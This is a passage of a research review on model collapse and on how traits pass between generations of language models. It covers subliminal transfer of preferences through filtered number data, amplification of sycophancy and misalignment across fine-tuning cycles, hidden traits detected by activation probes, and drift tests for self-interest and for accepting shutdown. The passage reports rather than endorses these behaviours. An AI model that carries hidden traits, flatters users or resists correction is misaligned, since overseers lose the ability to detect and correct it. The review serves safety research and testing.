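Discarding the most extreme 10% of outputs each generation removes more than half of the variance in ten generations. Accumulating data across generations slows the loss but can't stop it, because every new batch is narrower than the pool it came from.

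In the image experiments, ten parties each held a skewed share of the real images as a reference. The models generated four times as many images as needed, and a filter chose a quarter of them by comparison with one party's reference. The original images never joined the training pool. These are the FID scores after ten generations, where lower is better:

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
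|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Nearest to cluster centres (K-means) | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Nearest to the reference's average | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the reference's covariance | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Combined references, better of two versions | 71 | 65 | 69 |

Two of the three standard filters did worse than random choice on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but all three did better on faces. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so similar to each other that even a skewed reference captures their main features. When the references were representative samples, the standard filters also reduced collapse on CIFAR-10. FID didn't reflect all of the loss. On CIFAR-10, K-means improved FID slightly, but recall, which measures diversity, fell from 0.48 to 0.40.

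Combining the references gave the parties a shared approximation of the real data without exchanging images. This gave the best FID on all three datasets, but if most parties have a similar bias, the combined reference will have it too.

A developer can check for this problem before training by running the filter on held-out real data and comparing how often it keeps common and rare items. If it keeps 90% of common items but only 60% of a rare type, and each generation trains only on the filtered output of the last, the rare type's share falls by about a third each generation. A type that starts at 1% would fall to about 0.02% after ten generations, even if every item the filter kept was correct.

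## Testing whether behavioural traits are inherited

A trait is a behavioural tendency of a model, such as flattery, a political lean or a stated preference. Some traits pass to a successor through data in which no reader would notice them, and a filter can only remove what it detects. A developer therefore has to train the successor and test it to find out whether it has inherited a trait. Most published tests cover a single step from teacher to student, and a few follow a whole lineage.

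### One step through filtered numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this kind of transfer in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in 2026, and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The teacher gets a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves cats. It then continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything else. The student, a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, trains on the remaining numbers. Afterwards it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although the word never appeared in that training data.

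*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. Code and written reasoning also carried traits. Traits transferred only when the teacher and student shared a base model or had closely matched behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the shared-base condition. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss that trained the teacher. A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Suppose the teacher's own training moved its weights by a small step d. Its outputs then changed by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to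 each weight. A student that takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between the two steps is:

d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never against it, whatever the data are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem gives only the direction of the change, so experiments have to measure its size.

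König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, did this with two models. They changed the teachers by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained students on the teachers' benign outputs and tested them on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. In Qwen2.5, the transfer ratio reached 0.61. In Llama-2, transfer appeared abruptly once the steering passed a certain strength, with ratios of 0.25 and 0.32. These teachers wrote ordinary language, and the researchers filtered out broken text but not signs of the trait, so the data may have carried visible traces of it as well as hidden ones.

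Passing on a trait through a hidden signal usually takes a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, and treats the student model's task as recovering a faint signal from noise.

### Is low-rank training the cause?

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

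W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r sets how many independent directions it can have. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that transfer was weak when it was either too low or too high. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt when a Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers.

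| LoRA rank | Same system prompt in training and testing | No system prompt in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen. The researchers recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles when they switched on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen", and little of it when they switched the correction on everywhere else. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA settings and context, and an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

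Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw no transfer of animal preferences when they fully fine-tuned three open models. They instead see low-rank training as part of a mechanism. To get a vector for a trait, they subtracted a model's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under a prompt such as "You love cats". Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost eliminated the transfer. During training, the student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

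This account explains how a student can pick up a preference from numbers. The vector makes the model more likely to talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves the numbers, which the student can best imitate by learning the vector. A different model represents cats differently, so the same numbers do not lead it to the same vector. The account also predicts which traits students inherit. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly did not change Qwen's preferences, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

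How reliably the trait was passed on also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, passed it on reliably. Plain gradient descent did not, though it fitted the numbers about as well. Blank and colleagues found that under plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients drown out the trait's signal.

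The two groups agree on most of the facts, and "artifact" is a fair description of how easily the effect disappears. But the word also implies that full fine-tuning is safe, and the evidence for that is weaker. Blank and colleagues found that students can still learn steering vectors under full fine-tuning, though less strongly and consistently. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Developers who use LoRA should expect some hidden transfer between copies of the same model. There is reason to expect less transfer when all the weights are trained, but developers still need to check for it.

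### Seven traits over many generations

A single round of training cannot show whether a trait grows stronger over generations. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, using data that openly expressed the trait. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They introduced seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares.

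The seed model was fine-tuned on a small set of examples that showed the trait. It then wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it, and so on. For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

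The threshold keeps random variation in the scores from counting as growth. It also excludes slow growth, such as a gain of one point per cycle for ten cycles, and any growth in traits that start above 85.

Two of the three training methods were forms of imitation, one using chat answers and the other free-form documents. In the standard runs, every cycle restarted from the same initial model. Traits mostly faded or held steady. In the chat experiments, the trait "lucky" grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples and then 30 or 40 generated answers per cycle. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets preserved traits better but didn't strengthen them. "Bliss" stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in one set of runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles.

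The document experiments covered three traits and four models. The trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%. Misalignment and "bliss" grew in Qwen3-32B with 30 documents per cycle, but held steady or faded with 50.

Growth in the chat experiments was also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown, using the same seed model and settings but new random numbers. "Lucky" did not grow in any of ten repeats, and sycophancy grew in five of ten. When they retrained the seed model as well, neither trait grew in any repeat. Growth in the document experiments was somewhat more robust, since it still occurred after several changes to the batch size and learning rate.

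In datasets this small, a trait's frequency can change a lot by chance. Suppose half of a model's documents show a trait, and each successor copies the share in its sample exactly. By the drift formulas for a list of items, after ten generations the share has a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points with 30 documents per generation, but only 5 points with 1,000. Sampling drift alone could therefore produce some rises of 15 points in the small runs and almost none in the large ones. But drift would produce large falls as often as large rises, and here falls were more common, probably because every cycle restarted from a model without the trait and imperfect imitation left each student closer to that model.

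When a trait did grow in these experiments, coherence usually fell. One "lucky" model reached nearly the highest possible trait score while mostly repeating lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues describe this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, because a broken model is unlikely to spread. This works only if the developer measures coherence separately, since an incoherent model can still get a high trait score.

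### Why restarting matters

The remaining method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. After the first cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. This simulates a company whose users keep preferring the newest version.

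Traits grew across a wide range of settings, some to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. They mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Roe and colleagues found one exception, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where traits grew but stopped growing after the second cycle.

Imitation training has nothing more to change once the student matches its predecessor. These preference pairs instead reward the model for differing from the initial model, so the pressure to change continues however strong the trait has become. The penalty limits how far the model can move in a single cycle, but the reference model is the one that each cycle started from, so in a continued lineage the reference moves along with the trait.

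To see the difference in a simplified case, suppose 5% of the initial model's answers show a trait, and each cycle doubles the trait's odds compared with the model that cycle starts from.

| Cycle | Weights continued | Weights restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | 98% | 10% |

Continued training multiplies the odds again in every cycle, much as repeated selection by reward does. Restarting applies the multiplication only once.

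In most "lucky" runs that grew this way, coherence scores stayed fairly high. But selected runs examined more closely were damaged, with average sentence length collapsing by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues consider continued preference training the most worrying of their settings, because a model can become more biased while it still seems to work. Sycophancy could plausibly grow this way outside the laboratory, since users may keep rewarding answers that agree with them.

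### Ten generations of numbers

Vo and colleagues combined the two questions by following a hidden trait through a lineage. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 examples for each. Each teacher then wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences. The researchers kept only the sequences made up of digits, spaces and punctuation, and used them to train a fresh copy of the original model with LoRA at rank 16. That student wrote the numbers used to train the next, and the lineage continued for ten generations.

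The researchers gave every model 20 prompts asking it to choose an animal, ran each prompt three times, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. The teachers mentioned one every time. Across the three lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% (38 of 180 answers) in the tenth. The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers.

The first step is a poor guide to the later ones. If every step had kept 55.6% of the previous rate, as the first did, only about 0.3% of the original rate would have remained after ten. Between the first and tenth generations, the average step kept about 90%. The first step replaced text about owls with numbers, while every later step went from numbers to numbers. A developer who measures a single transfer and assumes the rest keep the same share could therefore greatly underestimate how long a trait lasts.

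These three lineages may not be typical. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds, and all eight always named the owl. But the share of their number outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers answered mostly in words. The researchers picked one lineage in advance and chose the other two for their high pass rates, so the decay rates describe lineages in which most of the teacher's data passed the filter.

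### A trait that the answers do not show

A count of owls misses a preference that the model has but does not express. Vo and colleagues therefore built a probe, a measurement of the model's activations. For a fixed set of prompts, they subtracted the original model's activations from each teacher's. To score a lineage, they averaged these differences for the teachers of the other two lineages and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction v. The probe score is how far a student has moved along it:

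score = v · (student's activations − original model's activations)

Leaving out the lineage's own teacher prevents that teacher's quirks from inflating the score. In the tenth generation, the students kept about 58% of their teachers' score in one of the later layers, compared with 21% of the teachers' owl mentions.

The two measurements separated completely when the researchers removed the default system prompt, under which every generation had trained. These are the results for the tenth generation, with the three lineages combined:

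| System prompt in testing | Answers that mention an owl | Tests with a positive probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 38 of 180 | 60 of 60 |
| None | 0 of 180 | 60 of 60 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 3 of 180 | 60 of 60 |

The teachers named owls in 75% to 87% of answers without a system prompt, so the keyword count works in that setting. Without the prompt, even first-generation students mentioned an owl in only 2 of 180 answers, so the behaviour did not fade gradually over the generations. The training seems to have tied the behaviour to the prompt from the start, which agrees with the wolf experiments by Nief and colleagues.

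A positive probe score does not prove that a model has a hidden preference. In one control lineage, the original model wrote the numbers without any training on owls, and its students scored close to zero. Another began with an owl-loving teacher whose outputs almost all failed the filter. Its students never picked up the behaviour, but under the usual system prompt they still scored 15% to 18% of their teacher's value. The successful lineages also scored positively on a decoy direction, which the researchers made by subtracting one set of dolphin prompts from another. The sign of the score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and comparing lineages is more informative. Without a system prompt, the successful lineages kept 26% to 29% of their teachers' score and the failed one kept none.

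Steering gave the best evidence that some of the trait remained. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original model, then added this vector to the original model's activations. Without a system prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers at the highest reported strength. Vectors from both control lineages produced no mentions of owls. The student's change in activations is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, although this doesn't prove that the same change causes the student's own answers.

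The probe has limited practical use because building it requires the original teachers and knowledge of the trait. It can only confirm that a known trait persists.

### Slow decay or a floor

Owl mentions might eventually disappear, or they might settle at a constant rate. Vo and colleagues fitted a curve for each possibility to the combined results. One curve decays towards zero as 0.57 · 0.91^t, where t is the generation. The other falls towards a floor, as 0.23 + 0.44 · 0.73^t. They give these predictions:

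| Generation | Observed | Decay to zero | Decay to a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 52% | 55% |
| 10 | 21% | 22% | 25% |
| 20 | – | 9% | 23% |
| 50 | – | 0.5% | 23% |

In the tenth generation, the curves differ by only about three percentage points, which is about the standard error for 180 answers. The standard error is larger if some prompts produce most of the owl answers. By a standard statistical criterion, the curve with a floor fits slightly better, but the ten measurements depend on one another and come from partly selected lineages. If either curve is right, ten more generations would probably be enough to tell which.

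The probe score poses the same problem over more generations. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.11, where t is the number of generations, so each doubling of t removes about 7% of it. A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the next three almost exactly. If this trend continued, the score would still be 45% of the teacher's after 100 generations, even though its limit is zero. For a developer planning ten or twenty generations, such a slow decline has nearly the same consequences as a score that levels off above zero.

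### Biases that grow

Wang saw political bias grow in GPT-2 as the model trained on its own documents, which seems to contradict the finding that traits rarely grow. The bias apparently grew without the severe loss of coherence that Roe and colleagues usually saw. Their document experiment is the nearest comparison, but it tested a different trait in different models, using different measures. GPT-2 is also much older and smaller than most of their models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights.

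Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, report a similar result for gender bias. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 28,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions, then on biographies the models had written. They report that bias grew whether each round continued from the last round's weights or restarted.

The detailed figures for continued training are less uniform than that summary. The main measure, a gap score, compares how often a model identifies the right profession for men and for women. When the models continued real biographies from their openings, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When they wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, it rose to 18.8 by the second round but had fallen back to 13.5 by the fifth. On a separate test, the models' preference for stereotyped sentences hardly changed overall.

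Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model visibly deteriorates. The first round supports this, because the gap rose in both versions while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. But their evidence that the models did not deteriorate in later rounds is weak. Perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and synthetic text often becomes easier to predict. MMLU accuracy fell from 42% to 32% in one version and to 25%, the level of guessing, in the other.

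Another difference between the studies may explain much of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Did researchers plant the trait? | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Yes | Restarted | Mostly faded or held steady |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Yes | Restarted | Mostly faded or held steady |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Yes | Continued | Grew |
| Vo and colleagues, owls | Yes | Restarted | Faded slowly |
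| Guo and colleagues, regular verb forms | No | Restarted | Grew |
| Proskurina and colleagues, gender bias | No | Both | Grew on the main measure, not always steadily |

Restarting returns each student to the original model's tendencies. Each restart therefore weakens a trait that researchers planted, because the original model lacks it, but can reinforce a trait that the original model or its training already favours. This explanation agrees with the theory of biased learners, and it would fit the GPT-2 result if the political lean came from GPT-2 itself. It remains a hypothesis until someone tests both kinds of trait in the same pipeline.

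Restarting therefore protects well against a trait that arose during later training, like the goblins, but much less against a bias in the model that every generation starts from.

### A test for a developer

A useful test compares several lineages that differ in one respect at a time. All should use the developer's own training method, filter and amount of data, because small changes in these reversed some of the results above.

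| Lineage | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|
| Teacher with the trait, restarted weights | How much passes through the data alone |
| Same teacher, continued weights | How much more passes through the weights |
| Unmodified teacher, same pipeline | Whether ordinary synthetic data shift the trait score |
| Human data, same number of rounds | Whether repeated training shifts it |
| Teacher with the opposite trait | Whether the original model favours one direction |

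If the trait and its opposite both fade at a similar rate, imitation is only losing information. If one fades and the other grows, the starting model or the training is biased, and restarting will not remove the bias.

The developer should run each lineage several times, starting with a newly trained teacher each time. Repeating only the later generations can make a fluke in one teacher look like a general result, as happened in the sycophancy runs. The developer should also include teachers whose outputs often fail the filter, and record how many examples reach each student, because a trait may seem to fade when the student merely had too little data.

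The developer should test the model with the system prompt used in training, with the one users will have, and with no system prompt. Each condition needs many different questions as well as many answers. If the true rate of a trait is 20%, an estimate from 60 independent answers has a standard error of about five percentage points, and an estimate from 1,000 has one of about 1.3. Even finding the trait in none of 60 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Repeated answers to the same question add less information than these figures suggest, because some questions bring out a trait much more readily than others.

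Tests should score coherence separately and also measure perplexity on human text and answer length, so that a string of emojis doesn't count as a stronger personality. People should read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Vo and colleagues did this for 340 answers, and the human rater agreed with the keyword count on every one.

Internal measurements are most useful when the behaviour seems to have disappeared. The developer can compare a student's probe score with those of the control lineages, include decoy directions in the comparison, and then steer the original model with the student's change in activations. If steering produces the trait and the same procedure with the control lineages does not, the developer should test more prompts before treating the trait as gone.

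## Measuring drift in released models and in web text

Outsiders can't retrain a released model to find out what it inherited. They can compare it with an earlier release or with real data, but the result depends on the measure they use. The table shows invented frequencies for four items, A to D, in real data and in three possible successor models. The last row shows the average loss on a test of 100 real items: 50 A, 30 B, 20 C and, by chance, no D.

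| | Real data | Successor that loses D | Successor that swaps A and B | Successor that evens everything out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 51% | 30% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 19% | 19% | 19% | 25% |
| D | 1% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Diversity H | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Surviving items | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0 | infinite | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Average test loss | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.39 |

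The Kullback-Leibler divergence adds up one term for each item, where p is the item's real frequency and q is the model's:

divergence = sum of p · ln(p / q)

Diversity doesn't depend on which item has which frequency, so the swap doesn't change it, and it is highest for the successor that makes all the frequencies equal. The number of surviving items changes only when D disappears.

With unlimited test data, average loss equals the divergence plus a constant, so the two measures rank models identically. But a test of 100 real items has a 37% chance of containing no D. On a test without D, the successor that lost D has a lower average loss than the real distribution, even though its divergence is infinite.

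Language models give every word a nonzero probability, so their divergence stays finite. If the first successor gave D a probability of one in a million, its divergence would be about 0.08, less than the swap's, even though D would have almost disappeared. Detecting the loss of rare items therefore requires testing for them directly.

### Predicting the loss of a rare type

A test for one rare type can also mislead if its category is too broad. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* gives an example from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds of retraining, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags fell to 57% of their original share. Noise that the researchers added to some of the synthetic data had pushed other pictures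 into the bag category and typical bags away from its centre. The researchers therefore track a core of typical examples inside each rare category.

Each model in the loop trains on 128 examples, of which a fixed number are real and the rest come from the previous model. A lineage fails if its final model produces the core less than half as often as it appears in the real data. Finding the settings that keep the risk of failure below, say, 20% would normally require running hundreds of lineages per setting.

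The method avoids most of this work by splitting the transition between generations into two parts. The first is the chance that the next training set contains a given number of rare examples, which can be calculated exactly from the current model's output and the real data. If a type makes up 5% of both, a set of 128 examples contains 6.4 of that type on average, but there is an 11% chance that it contains three or fewer. The second is how the model responds to its training set, which the researchers measure by training many separate models for one generation on sets with different numbers of rare examples. Combining the two parts gives the probabilities for one generation, and applying these six times gives the risk after six generations.

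The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the lineages that tested them. For nine of ten small generators of two-dimensional data, the forecast risk was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, the error was 16.4 points because the model's response changed from round to round. A short trial over several generations revealed this, so a developer would need such a trial before relying on single-generation measurements.

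On Fashion-MNIST, they used the learner's measured bias to forecast how noise would change the settings at which the risk reaches 20%. The average error was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for the pure drift formula, which assumes each model copies the proportions in its data. However, the generators and training sets were tiny, and the tests included no language models. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which rare type to watch.

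### The smallest change a test can detect

Testers usually compare the behaviour of two models by asking both the same questions and having another model label the answers. Small differences can easily be noise. Kaplan (2026) estimates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

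Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. His test has 30 questions on self-interest, which check whether a model turns down resources or access it does not need, and another 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests.

He first runs a null test in which every model answers every question twice. The model doesn't change between rounds, so any difference is noise. On self-interest, the share of aligned answers typically differed by about three percentage points. In 40 such comparisons, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, as expected by chance.

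Kaplan then calculates the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) · standard error = 2.8 · standard error

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Different wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan treats each question and all its wordings as one unit when he estimates the standard error.

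He tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions. Its answers varied little, so the test could detect a change as small as about three points. The smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

The judge model, which labelled the answers, caused 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. More questions would therefore reduce the variability more than a better judge would. The judge's biases largely cancel when it labels both models in the same way, but the comparison will still miss any change the judge can't detect.

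These limits make a negative result more informative, because a tester can report that any drift is probably smaller than, say, three points instead of reporting "no drift".

### When reasoning hides the change

To test the method on known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He compared each fine-tuned model with a version fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning itself. The table shows the change in aligned answers to the self-interest questions, in percentage points. Llama has no reasoning phase.

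| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At a harmful share of 75%, Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on, but the same weights gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. In a separate run at this share, even a little reasoning hid most of the change. The drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens, although that limit usually cut the reasoning short.

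Kaplan offers several explanations, which may all be partly right. The training answers contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training another chance to influence the answer. Reasoning makes even the version trained on correct advice more aligned, which leaves less room at the top of the scale for differences to show, but this effect is too small to explain a gap of 30 points.

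When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the drift at 75% fell from 23 to 15 points. A reasoning phase may therefore help regardless of its content, but this result is less certain than the others. Qwen's aligned answers also didn't seem to mask misalignment, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in less than 2% of replies.

Qwen's internal activations shifted steadily as the share of harmful training data rose. Similarly, the activation probe found traces of the owl preference when the answers showed none. But such readings are hard to interpret on their own, because training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making Qwen's answers less aligned.

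Kaplan produced this drift by fine-tuning on harmful advice rather than by training each model on the last, and he did only one training run for most of the proportions of harmful advice he tested. His results are still a good reason to test a successor with reasoning both on and off, especially since operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

### What changes between releases

Even when outsiders measure a reliable difference between two releases, they can't tell whether new training data, a new reward or something else caused it. A provider can also update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

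Developers of open models often release two versions: a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained model, which has been trained further to be a useful assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared such pairs on Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people judged whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. The researchers measured each model's average loss on the answers people gave, so a lower loss means a more human-like model.

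Newer base models in the Qwen family were generally more human-like. But the gap between base and instruction-tuned models widened with each release:

| Release | Average gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Even the largest gap is small by the usual standards of psychology. A gap can also widen because the base model improves and the assistant doesn't, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer assistants are less human-like than older ones.

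The two versions in each pair share the same pre-training, so the gap between them must come from post-training. It's harder to say which part. Recycled answers from earlier models could contribute, but so could developers' deliberate efforts, such as training assistants to avoid the mistakes people make in reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues found some of the largest gaps in reasoning tasks, which fits the second explanation.

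They also found that sharpening, in which post-training merely makes a model's answers less varied, is not enough to explain the gap. If it were, the post-trained models' most likely answer would match people's choices at least as often as the base model's does, but it matched them less often.

Post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments, became better at predicting people's responses in new ones. What a model is trained to do therefore seems to matter more than whether it is trained further.

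The improvement in base models is mildly reassuring about synthetic text on the web, but it doesn't show that such text is harmless. Successive releases also differ in training methods and amount of data, and those changes could outweigh any damage.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced lineages on a much larger scale. They collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many records name the model that the developer started from, which links a parent to its child. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants in a tree spanning five generations.

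A child model can be a fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted version of its parent, or a merger of several models. To compare related models, Laufer and colleagues kept only the fine-tuning links, which give each model at most one parent. They then measured how similar the models' records were by how often each term appeared, giving more weight to unusual terms.

Models from the same family had more similar records than random pairs of models. Siblings, which are models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more alike on average than a parent and its child. If changes were rare and random, siblings would be less alike than a parent and its child, because they would differ by two sets of changes instead of one. Siblings must therefore often have changed in the same direction.

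To find these directions, the researchers looked at which trait tended to replace which between parent and child, and arranged the traits in the order that best fitted those changes. The replacements overwhelmingly ran one way:

| Record | More common upstream | More common downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Restrictive or commercial, such as Llama 3's | Permissive, such as Apache 2.0, or copyleft, which requires derivatives to stay open |
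| Languages | Many languages | English only |
| Documentation | Long and specific | Short, often from a template or generated automatically |

Some of the new licences departed from the parent model's terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with licences, and that the market favours English-language products.

Most of these changes were made by developers rather than inherited by the models. A developer chooses the licence and fills in the list of languages. A model listed as English-only may have lost some ability in other languages, or the developer may have tested it only in English. The study therefore gives good evidence that developers change models in similar ways, but little evidence about how the models behave.

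The family trees also track weights rather than training text. If a model learned from another model's answers but started from different weights, the records would not normally list it as that model's descendant. The trees therefore omit much of the inheritance that matters for model collapse.

### How much web text comes from AI

Estimates of AI text on the web range from 2.5% to 74%, largely because they count different things:

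| Source | Pages examined | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | Old and new pages in a July 2026 crawl | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in the same crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published sites, by mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted text | 35% |
| Law | New pages in April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |
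| Law | The same | AI text only | 2.5% |

The most recent estimate comes from Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center report. They drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls that Common Crawl, a public web archive, made between January 2021 and July 2026. An open detector from Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The estimate counts every page that scored at least 0.2, so it includes pages that people wrote and then edited heavily with AI.

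The detector flagged about 1% of pages before ChatGPT appeared, and most of these were probably false alarms. If the false-alarm rate hasn't changed, the July 2026 figure should be about 9% rather than 10%. Pangram's commercial detector agreed with the open one on 96% of pages and showed a similar trend.

The 35% figure is a less certain estimate for new pages in general. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in the July sample could contribute to it. Dated pages are also not a random sample of the web.

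Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached the same figure for an earlier period using a different method. They sampled sites from the Internet Archive for 33 monthly periods, took the oldest saved copy of each page and tested its longest paragraph if that had at least 100 words. They chose Pangram's commercial detector after comparing four. It made no errors in telling human from AI text above 50 words, but those tests used only 20 human and 20 AI texts for each length range.

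Both studies used Pangram detectors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The detector also failed to recognise text from two older OpenAI models, so the estimate of zero machine-written text before ChatGPT may be too low.

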